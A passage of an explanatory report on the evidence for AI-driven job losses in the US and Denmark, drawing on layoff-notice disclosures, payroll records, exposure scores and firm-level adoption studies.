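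The surveys also differ in timing. Yotzov and colleagues and Baslandze and colleagues both finished their surveys in January 2026, before the five straight months in which AI was the leading stated reason for job cuts. The New York Fed's survey is the only one that overlaps with those months, and the only one that found AI layoffs becoming more common.

Other answers from the finance chiefs offer a better argument for AI washing. On average, they said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the gain from the same executives' estimates of how AI had changed their revenue and employment, and it was much smaller in every major industry. The researchers think the revenue is probably still to come, or that AI has improved quality in ways sales don't yet show. They may be right, but the executives still credited AI with more than their own figures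 could support, and they did so in a confidential survey, where they had no investors to impress. Some of the overstatement of AI's role in layoff announcements could therefore be sincere.

Executives also have a limited view of AI. Those in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They should know how many people their companies have dismissed, but to answer the question about AI, they have to estimate how many they would have employed without it, which few companies have any reason to work out.

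### New York's question on layoff notices

In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told New York State's labor department to collect more information from employers that file WARN notices. Since March 2025 the notice form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick the box must name the technology.

About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, the National Law Review reported. The state's notice rules apply to employers with 50 or more staff, compared with 100 under federal law, and can cover layoffs of as few as 25 people, according to *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* from SHRM, the professional association for personnel managers.

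Taken at face value, the fact that none of the 160 companies ticked the box suggests that automation played a part in the layoffs at fewer than about 2% of them. If automation had contributed at 5% of these companies and all of them answered truthfully, the chance that none would tick the box would be 0.95 to the 160th power, or about 1 in 3,700. If the true share were 1%, the chance would be 20%.

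That is hard to believe, because the question covers every kind of automation, including warehouse robots and self-service checkouts, and asks only whether technology *contributed*. An employer could tick the box even if weak sales were the main cause. Challenger, Gray & Christmas looks for the main reason, so the form should produce more positive answers than the firm's count does. In the same region, 4% of the service firms using AI told the New York Fed in August 2026 that they had laid people off because of it. That survey came after the form's first year and covers many firms too small to file a notice, but it gives some idea of what employers will say anonymously.

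More likely, employers saw no advantage in ticking the box. Doing so could attract attention from reporters, unions and regulators. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), said that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

The count of zero is therefore poor evidence that AI caused no layoffs in New York. But it shows that employers' answers depend on who is asking. In the months when no employer in New York checked the box, companies across the country publicly attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI.

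### Laws that would require reporting

Lawmakers have responded by asking for more disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 951 on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers will have to state in their layoff notices when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure. The state will publish a summary every quarter and study AI's effect on hiring. The law does not change the penalties or the size of layoff that requires notice, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, an analysis by the law firm Littler. Small layoffs will therefore stay out of the data, and California, like New York, will rely on employers' own judgment of the cause.

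Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers that file layoff notices to state whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.

A New York bill would go further than either. It would require annual reports from publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, whether or not they had laid anyone off, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). They would have to report the number of workers displaced by AI, the hours of work it had reduced, the jobs and hours it had added, and the positions they had chosen not to refill because of it. Neither layoff notices nor the Challenger count includes those unfilled positions. The legislature passed the bill in its 2026 session, but in late August its sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it.

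Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. The bill would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a version in the House in June 2026. Neither bill had become law as of early December.

A legal duty to report should produce more answers than New York's checkbox did, particularly if it comes with definitions and penalties, but it can't make the answers accurate on its own. To count the jobs it has left unfilled because of AI, an employer has to guess how many people it would otherwise have hired, and two honest managers at the same company might give quite different numbers.

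### What a stated reason can prove

An employer's explanation is more credible when giving it could hurt the employer. Telling investors that AI is making the company leaner carries little risk and may raise the share price, so it is weak evidence. A company that ticked New York's box, knowing the state might ask questions, would be giving much stronger evidence. The same test applies to denials. Montefiore's objection to the nurses' account is weak evidence about its software, because agreeing would have brought obligations under the union contract.

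Outsiders can also check a claim about AI more easily when it names the work affected. Both Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labor-data company Lightcast say that an employer's plan must name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The union's account of Montefiore identifies the supplier, the task and the 12 posts, so an outsider could check whether the software uses AI for these reviews and whether anyone has since taken over the nurses' work. Visa's statement that AI would reshape its work has no comparable details to check.

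Even a detailed and honest reason for job cuts can be wrong about the cause. For example, a company whose sales have fallen might need to save 1,000 salaries. Because its chatbot can handle most customer calls, it dismisses 1,000 call-center workers instead of spreading the cuts across the business. Its managers sincerely say that AI made the cuts possible. But without the chatbot, the fall in sales would still have led the company to cut about 1,000 jobs elsewhere. AI changed which workers were dismissed but had little effect on how many. If sales had been strong, the company might have kept its call-center staff and used the chatbot to serve more customers. Measuring AI's effect on the number of jobs requires a comparison with similar workers or companies that AI affected less, which a layoff announcement doesn't provide.

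## Payroll and survey records by occupation and age

Economists usually make this comparison between occupations. They sort jobs by how much of the work AI could do, then check whether employment in the more exposed jobs has grown more slowly than in the less exposed ones since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Interest rates, tariffs and the war affect both groups, and their effects cancel out if they are about equally strong in each. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether these effects are equally strong.

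### How researchers score exposure

The most widely used exposure scores come from a study by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. The study uses O*NET, a government database that lists the tasks in around 800 occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks. If a job has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, two score 0.5 and four score 0, its exposure is 0.5.

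These scores describe what AI could do in theory. For example, the study rates authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has not seen anyone use Claude for it. Anthropic therefore built a second measure, "observed exposure", which counts a task only if people already use Claude for it at work. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, score zero. This measure is limited because it reflects one company's customers, who use Claude heavily for coding.

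Neither score predicts whether a job will disappear. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, a company could employ half as many, or it could order much more software because it is cheaper.

### What the payroll records show

The best-known study of this kind uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's clients from January 2021 to June 2026, so that companies joining or leaving ADP don't distort the trend. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The three Stanford economists sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and workers into six groups by age. They first published the study in August 2025. Their full revision, released in August 2026, reports six facts.

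The first finding is that AI has not caused widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The second finding, which made the study famous, concerns workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, they would have had 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022, rather than 89. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe young workers' employment in exposed jobs as 19% below where it would otherwise be. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

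Part of the 19% gap could come from young people taking less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones, so it doesn't measure how many lost their jobs or are out of work. For example, if exposed and less exposed occupations would each have employed 1,000 young people, but 50 chose less exposed jobs instead, the totals would be 950 and 1,050, a gap of almost 10% with just as many people working. Some of this may have happened in the ADP sample, where total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9% because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. Young workers still fell behind older ones, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

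Third, the gap has kept widening. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three economists work, now publishes a monthly dashboard based on the same kind of data. In its October 2026 update, employment of young men fell by 3.1% over the latest year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew by 1.1% in the least exposed fifth. Employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth, but also by 3.6% in the least exposed. AI is unlikely to explain young women's losses in the least exposed fifth, which includes jobs such as cleaning. However, that fifth accounts for only 6.4% of employment in the sample, so a one-year change in it may be mostly noise.

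The fourth fact, that the gap comes from hiring, matters most for layoff counts and needs a fuller account below.

The fifth fact is the study's best evidence that AI is involved. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to automate tasks or to help them do the tasks themselves. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly automate. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation higher on automation, and this difference shrank steadily with age. Using Claude for help was not associated with a similar decline, and among workers in their forties it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. High interest rates do not readily explain why the declines were concentrated in jobs that people automate with Claude.

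Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books, which is most of what new graduates offer, but not the judgment that comes with experience. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on book knowledge. But that relationship is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, so it may only reflect a weak job market for graduates in general.

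Sixth, pay has barely reacted. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs, and starting pay for young hires shows no obvious relationship with exposure. A fall in demand for young workers would normally push their pay down as well, although employers are slow to cut salaries. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly exposed, well-paid jobs.

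### How 13% became 19%

The study's August 2025 version put the relative decline at 13%, and a November version put it at 16%. Both figures came from a regression with firm-level controls, which compares changes in jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same company. If a software company halves all its hiring because sales are weak, employment of young workers falls in both kinds of jobs, and the regression does not attribute that shared decline to AI exposure.

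The 19% figure has no such controls. Without them, the gap was 15% in the data to July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months. The rest of the apparent rise from 13% comes from the change in method.

The estimates with firm-level controls have meanwhile weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations, filled in missing codes, and reran the regression on data through June 2026 with the sample rules of August 2025. The estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from 11.7 log points to 5.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (At this size, a log point is close to 1%.) The estimated decline in the next most exposed fifth grew from 10.5 to 12.8. With looser rules that keep more companies in the sample, the estimates are 6.8 and 11.3, both significant.

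The declines within companies therefore remain, but they are much smaller than 19%. They are also largest in the group just below the most exposed fifth. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the most exposed fifth to have the largest declines. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary published with the revision, the economists acknowledge that the sensitivity of these estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused.

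### Fewer hires or more departures

ADP's records show whether a group of workers shrank because employers hired fewer people or because more people left. A worker who appears on a company's payroll this month but not last month counts as a hire, and one who disappears counts as a separation.

Hiring and separation rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of AI exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, the opposite of what a wave of AI layoffs would produce. But hiring rates in the two groups of jobs diverged after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

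A hypothetical company employs 1,000 people aged 22 to 25. Each year 250 of them turn 26, and the company hires 250 people aged 22 to replace them. If it starts hiring only 200 a year, it will employ 800 people in this age group after four years. That is a 20% fall without any dismissals, about the size of the gap in the study.

Like attrition, this does not appear in layoff counts, so July's low count of announced job cuts is compatible with the gap.

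ADP's payroll records, as the economists use them, count quits and layoffs together as separations. Quits have fallen across the country, so layoffs of young workers in AI-exposed occupations could have risen somewhat while total separations fell.

Household survey data make this less likely. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed article, Atkinson and Yamco used the Current Population Survey, which is the source of the official unemployment rate and interviews the same people over several months. They found no increase in young workers moving from highly exposed jobs into unemployment. Unemployed people who had last worked in those jobs found work at about the same rate as others. The change was among people entering the labor force, for instance straight from college. The share of young entrants who found a highly exposed job in their first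 month had fallen by more than three percentage points since November 2023, while the share finding a job with low exposure had held steady. Atkinson and Yamco checked earlier business cycles and found that this pattern is not typical of a slowdown.

By contrast, Hyman and colleagues, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found suggestive evidence in California's unemployment claims that layoffs had risen among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Both findings could be right, since California has unusually many technology companies.

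### Interest rates, technology hiring and the pandemic

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When rates rise, companies become cautious about hiring and often stop taking on inexperienced workers first. If occupations exposed to AI are also more sensitive to interest rates, higher rates alone could explain the gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with another team's estimates of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. Exposed occupations are less sensitive on the whole, because the most sensitive jobs are in fields such as construction. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the estimate. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. The test isn't conclusive, since the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect how interest rates affect industries that make goods. They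 may miss the effect on office jobs in 2022.

The objection that the result reflects the end of the boom in technology hiring is easier to answer. Technology companies, where many employees are in highly exposed jobs, hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. But the result barely changes when the economists leave out all computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology companies. Young customer service representatives, who work in many industries, show a decline similar to that of young software developers.

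Geographic differences are less useful for separating the effects of AI from those of changes in technology hiring. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but by only 7% in the South and 9% in the Midwest. It also fell most in the states where people use Claude most. AI would produce that pattern, but so would trouble in technology and finance, which are concentrated in many of the same places.

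The most serious timing problem is that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs held up much better during the pandemic, when many of them could work from home. Their lead over the least exposed group grew by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain. Frank and colleagues (2026) also found that exposed jobs had been deteriorating before ChatGPT's release.

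Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pandemic lead had disappeared by November 2022. A simple return to normal should have stopped there, but the relative decline continued for another 17 points. This is a good argument against a mere rebound from the pandemic, but a weaker one against lasting changes, such as remote work or the damage that school closures did to students' skills, because their effects need not have stopped at the old level.

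The economists' earlier work also suggests that AI did not cause the first part of the decline. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, their February 2026 update found that, with the broadest set of controls, the fall in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. The 19% figure is measured from November 2022, so it includes more than a year of declines that were probably due mainly to other factors.

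### Education and remote work

The table shows how much the estimate depends on what the economists control for. It gives young workers' employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, minus their growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Controls | Companies in the data since 2018 | Companies in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
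| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for education cuts the estimate by half or more, and no other single control makes a large difference. The figures in the last two rows are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Something other than AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates in general, who also happen to work in exposed jobs. If so, the smaller estimates, which control for education, are closer to the truth. But AI may instead be hurting graduates because it can do what college teaches, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the two ends of a range.

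The data can't easily show whether AI or a general problem for graduates explains the fall in young employment, because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates. Among occupations with few graduates, young employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which supports the AI explanation. Among occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young employment fell at most levels of exposure, with only small differences between them, which supports a general problem for graduates. Both explanations are probably partly right.

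Two studies using different data disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI and fewer junior jobs. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that employers hire fewer juniors into jobs people can do from home, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, they found that accounting for remote work removes most of the link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's payroll records and found that the link with AI became stronger, while the link with remote work faded. Payroll records are more reliable on who actually has a job, but the profiles cover companies that don't use ADP.

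### Whether the gap exists nationally

Compared with American employers overall, the ADP sample overrepresents large companies, manufacturers and jobs with high AI exposure, and underrepresents shops and restaurants. It also includes only companies that stayed with ADP throughout, so it misses start-ups and firms that closed.

The economists compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the national survey, the gap was 2.2 points, small enough to be due to chance. Part of the difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights different groups. Counting respondents without weights raises the national gap to 4.7 points, about a third of ADP's.

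The gap was similar in both sources for professional services, information and finance, at 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. The sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. In the survey, employment of young workers in these sectors grew by 13% in the most exposed occupations and shrank by 12% in the least exposed, whereas ADP's records show a small gap in the usual direction. One possible explanation is that young people who would once have taken office jobs at banks or consulting firms are taking them at hospitals, schools and public agencies, many of which are outside ADP's sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the concern that workers may be moving to employers their data don't cover.

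The decline in white-collar business services looks real, since two independent sources show it at about the same size. The 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country. Tucker (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on government administrative records, shows a similar pattern by age and industry, which supports the direction of the result but not its size.

### The mix of occupations

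The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, takes a broader approach. If AI were transforming the economy, it argues, people would be moving out of some occupations and into others unusually fast. Its tracker measures this with a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment:

D = ½ × Σ |share at the end − share at the start|

Take an economy with only three occupations:

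| Occupation | Share at the start | Share at the end | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Office clerks | 30% | 27% | 3 points |
| Nurses | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The changes add up to 10 percentage points. This sum counts each move twice, once in the occupation the worker leaves and once in the one they enter, so the index is half of it, or 5%. This means that 5% of workers would have to change occupation to turn the first mix into the second.

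The lab's first report, written with researchers at the Brookings Institution, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet were spreading, but the change had sped up before ChatGPT appeared. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly moved.

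A year later, in its analysis of 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and shifts in the mix of occupations still did not clearly follow the arrival of AI, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reported. Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn (2026), from the same lab, also accounted for underlying differences between AI-exposed and other occupations and found no effect on total employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

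These results are consistent with the payroll study, which also found no large effect on workers as a whole. The index doesn't account for age, so it would be zero if companies replaced every 23-year-old programmer with a 45-year-old one. It also doesn't identify causes, so a high value could come from a hospital building boom as easily as from AI. The researchers fairly described their method as one that could miss a small stove fire but not a house fire. The results are good evidence that AI had not caused mass displacement by the autumn of 2026.

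### Unemployment among exposed workers

Anthropic used unemployment as its main measure of harm in a 2026 study because employment can fall for harmless reasons, such as more young people going to graduate school. Using the Current Population Survey, it compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI against the 30% with none. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen very slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is indistinguishable from zero.

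Anthropic sells AI and may have an interest in a reassuring answer, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been among the most outspoken in warning of mass job losses. The survey data are public, so others can check the result. In July 2026, Anthropic's Peter McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, according to Fortune (2026).

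The more important limit is that, by Anthropic's estimate, the study could detect only differences of about one percentage point or more between the groups. A quarter of the labor force is roughly 42 million people, so one point is more than 400,000. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI from January to November 2026. Even if every one of those cuts had left an exposed worker in the United States unemployed, the study would probably have missed the effect.

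Unemployment by occupation is also a poor measure of how many young people can't get a first job in their field, because the survey records an unemployed person's last job, not the one they want. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who can't find work as a programmer but is counted as an unemployed barista because their last job was in a coffee shop.

Anthropic also looked at hiring and found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by an average of 14% since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2022. There was no such fall among older workers. The estimate is barely statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. Still, the payroll study, which used different data and a different measure of exposure, also found that the change is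 in hiring.

Two studies from September 2026 avoid the problem of the missing occupation by looking at graduates directly. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment among 22 to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026. A new class enters the job market in those months, and graduate unemployment is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. It did not spike in 2026 compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

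*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, groups graduates by the AI exposure of their college major, which they have even before a first job. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by five percentage points. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates in general, so a bad year for computer science majors might not show in an average that includes nurses and teachers. Graduates who settle for worse-paid jobs are not unemployed, so an unemployment rate would miss much of what the Census paper measures. The base years also matter, because Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the four years before it, and the gap in the payroll data had already reached 15% by July 2025. If hiring had worsened gradually since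 2024, there would be no reason to expect a sudden spike in one summer.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness in the job market for young people. Unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The argument is fair for youth unemployment as a whole and fits the general slump in hiring, but a comparison of two such large groups is too coarse to rule out an additional effect on some graduates.

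### Why national totals hardly change

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. These workers, the group with the 19% gap, were therefore about 4.2% of all workers in the sample. Their employment fell behind by 21 percentage points, or about 0.9% of total employment (21% of 4.2%). Over the same period, employment in the sample grew by 6%.

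A 0.9% share of the country's roughly 160 million payroll jobs would be about 1.4 million jobs over 43 months, or 33,000 a month. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes that the ADP sample represents the whole economy and that nobody moved from an exposed job to a less exposed one. If the national gap were only a sixth as large, as the comparison with the American Community Survey suggests, the figure would be between 5,000 and 6,000 a month. Both figures are well below the smallest monthly change the official payroll survey can reliably detect, which is about 122,000. The Yale tracker would also show little change even in the worst case, because moving 0.9% of workers to other occupations changes the dissimilarity index by less than one point.

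The effect on unemployment is just as hard to see. Atkinson and Yamco found that the share of young workers employed in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. People aged 20 to 24 are about 9% of the labor force, so this 0.9-point fall equals about 0.08% of the labor force. Even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points in almost three years, as much as it moved between June and July 2026.

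Some researchers do see a large shortfall in the totals. The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace, according to a November 2026 report by RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped found, and the Burning Glass Institute. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people companies never hired, which agrees with the payroll evidence.

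But the researchers compare against a past trend rather than against similar workers whom AI affects less. They note that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The labor force also grew faster from 2005 to 2019 than it does now, and this slowdown may explain some of the 1.5 million missing jobs.

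## Firms that adopt AI compared with firms that do not

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do in a job, but they don't measure whether an employer uses it. Two banks may employ the same kinds of clerks when only one uses AI. Interest rates and tariffs affect both banks, so if AI is reducing employment, the bank that uses it should cut jobs or hiring more than the other.

But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do tend to differ from the others before they adopt it. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) followed 5,414 multinational firms, 62% of which had bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, by mid-2025. The eventual buyers had hired heavily in the technology boom of 2021 and slowed hiring sharply in 2022, before the corporate version of Copilot existed.

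In a simple comparison of firms before and after ChatGPT's release, technical hiring fell 10.1% at AI buyers relative to non-buyers, because the buyers had been hiring unusually fast before the release. Their technical staff rose 6.7% relative to non-buyers, because the people hired in that boom still worked there. A reader could therefore conclude from the same data that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, even if AI had no effect.

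### Copilot and the timing of contract reviews

A fair test needs some firms to adopt AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to hiring. Raymond and Dillon used the dates of large companies' contract reviews with GitHub, which were set before Copilot's launch. All the firms in their sample already stored their code on GitHub's platform. New software needs approval from lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers, and a contract review already brings them together. A firm with a review in February 2023 was therefore likely to buy Copilot sooner than one with a review in November.

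A year after their review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. They were also hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so the effect on those firms must have been much larger than the average. In logarithms, a 7.6% fall is −0.079, and the calculation is:

effect of adopting = effect of review on hiring ÷ effect of review on adoption = −0.079 ÷ 0.193 ≈ −0.41

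This means about 34% fewer technical hires a month. A quarterly estimate gives a 29% fall, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The evidence that hiring slowed is fairly good, but the size of the effect at adopting firms is quite uncertain.

Firms adjusted by slowing hiring, not by laying people off. The number of technical workers who quit or lost their jobs did not detectably change, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of its technical staff. That is too small to show up clearly in total employment after one year.

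Reviews held before Copilot was on sale had no effect on technical hiring, which suggests that the reviews do not simply coincide with annual budget cuts. Firms also kept hiring accountants at the same rate after the 2023 reviews, which counts against a general freeze on office jobs.

The fall in hiring was also too selective to look like an ordinary slowdown. Among firms that adopted AI because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. Hiring of experienced engineers did not detectably fall, though the new recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience on average. Junior hiring held up in technical jobs that involve less coding, such as cybersecurity. Neither the amount of coding in a job nor its seniority predicted the fall by itself, so a score for a whole occupation could easily fail to show it.

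Technical hiring across the sample fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of the fall to Copilot, depending on how widely their estimates apply. On these estimates, at least 49% of the fall had other causes, which is a problem for comparisons between occupations, including the payroll study of young workers.

Those shares amount to 1.7 to 8.1 fewer hires per firm each quarter, or roughly 3,000 to 15,000 a month across all 5,414 firms worldwide. The upper monthly figure is larger than the 10,970 cuts that US employers attributed to AI in July 2026, but the Challenger count would not include any of these missing hires. The same figure is about 0.3% of the roughly five million hires that US employers make in a month.

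Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The study could therefore use licensing records that outsiders rarely see, but Microsoft has a commercial interest in the results.

### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) reached a much more positive result in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*. They matched payments through Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment service, to workforce records for 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

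They then compared adopters with similar firms that adopted later. Over the following two years, headcount at the third of adopters that spent the most per employee grew by an average of 10.2% relative to the later adopters, and their entry-level headcount grew by 12%. The other adopters showed no detectable change in either.

Later adopters are a better comparison group than firms that never buy AI, but the heavy spenders are still unusual. Heavy spenders had 27 employees on average, and the typical one had grown by about 9% in the year before adopting. Venture capitalists had backed 34% of all adopters but under 10% of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same few months, and the new jobs would look like an effect of AI under this method.

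The estimates give some reason to suspect this. Headcounts at heavy spenders already differed significantly from those at comparison firms in three of the 11 months tested before adoption. The estimated gain also grows to 57% by the end of the second year, a large gain to attribute to software that initially cost about $34 per employee a month.

The gains were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. They also affected few workers, since almost 95% of adopters' employees worked at firms where headcount did not detectably change. This share is based on multiplying the number of firms by their average size, which gives about 44,000 employees at heavy spenders and 768,000 at the other adopters.

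Kharazian and colleagues measured headcount rather than hires and departures. Their results are evidence against large net job losses at these firms, but can't show whether some firms laid people off while hiring other people. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio Labs, the data company that supplied the workforce records.

A Census Bureau survey gives a less favorable picture of heavy AI use. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found employment reductions at only 2% of firms using AI. But employment tended to decline at firms that deployed AI across business functions and invested in its operation. This is a correlation, like much of the evidence that heavy users grow, but it comes from a nationally representative sample rather than one company's customers.

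Economists at the European Central Bank found no significant difference in job creation or destruction between businesses that use AI and those that don't, according to Tom's Hardware. The heaviest users were slightly more likely to hire, which the economists attributed to firms using AI for research and innovation.

### Danish workplaces

The Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), has the best employment records of these comparisons. It links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of monthly pay, hours and jobs, which don't depend on people updating an online profile. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and accounting.

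About 43% of workers in the survey said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that total hours worked had changed similarly in both groups by December 2024, and their data rule out effects larger than 2%. They also found no sign that the workplaces encouraging chatbot use had laid off more people or slowed their hiring.

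The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reached much the same conclusion. It ruled out average effects on pay and hours larger than 1% (FlowingData, 2025). The revision has a wider margin of error and newly emphasizes how work has changed. Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output.

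Early-career employment has declined in several exposed Danish occupations, as it has in the US, but it declined no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbots than at other workplaces. The early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Even on the least favorable estimate consistent with the data, adoption would explain only 0.14 points of that decline, less than a quarter.

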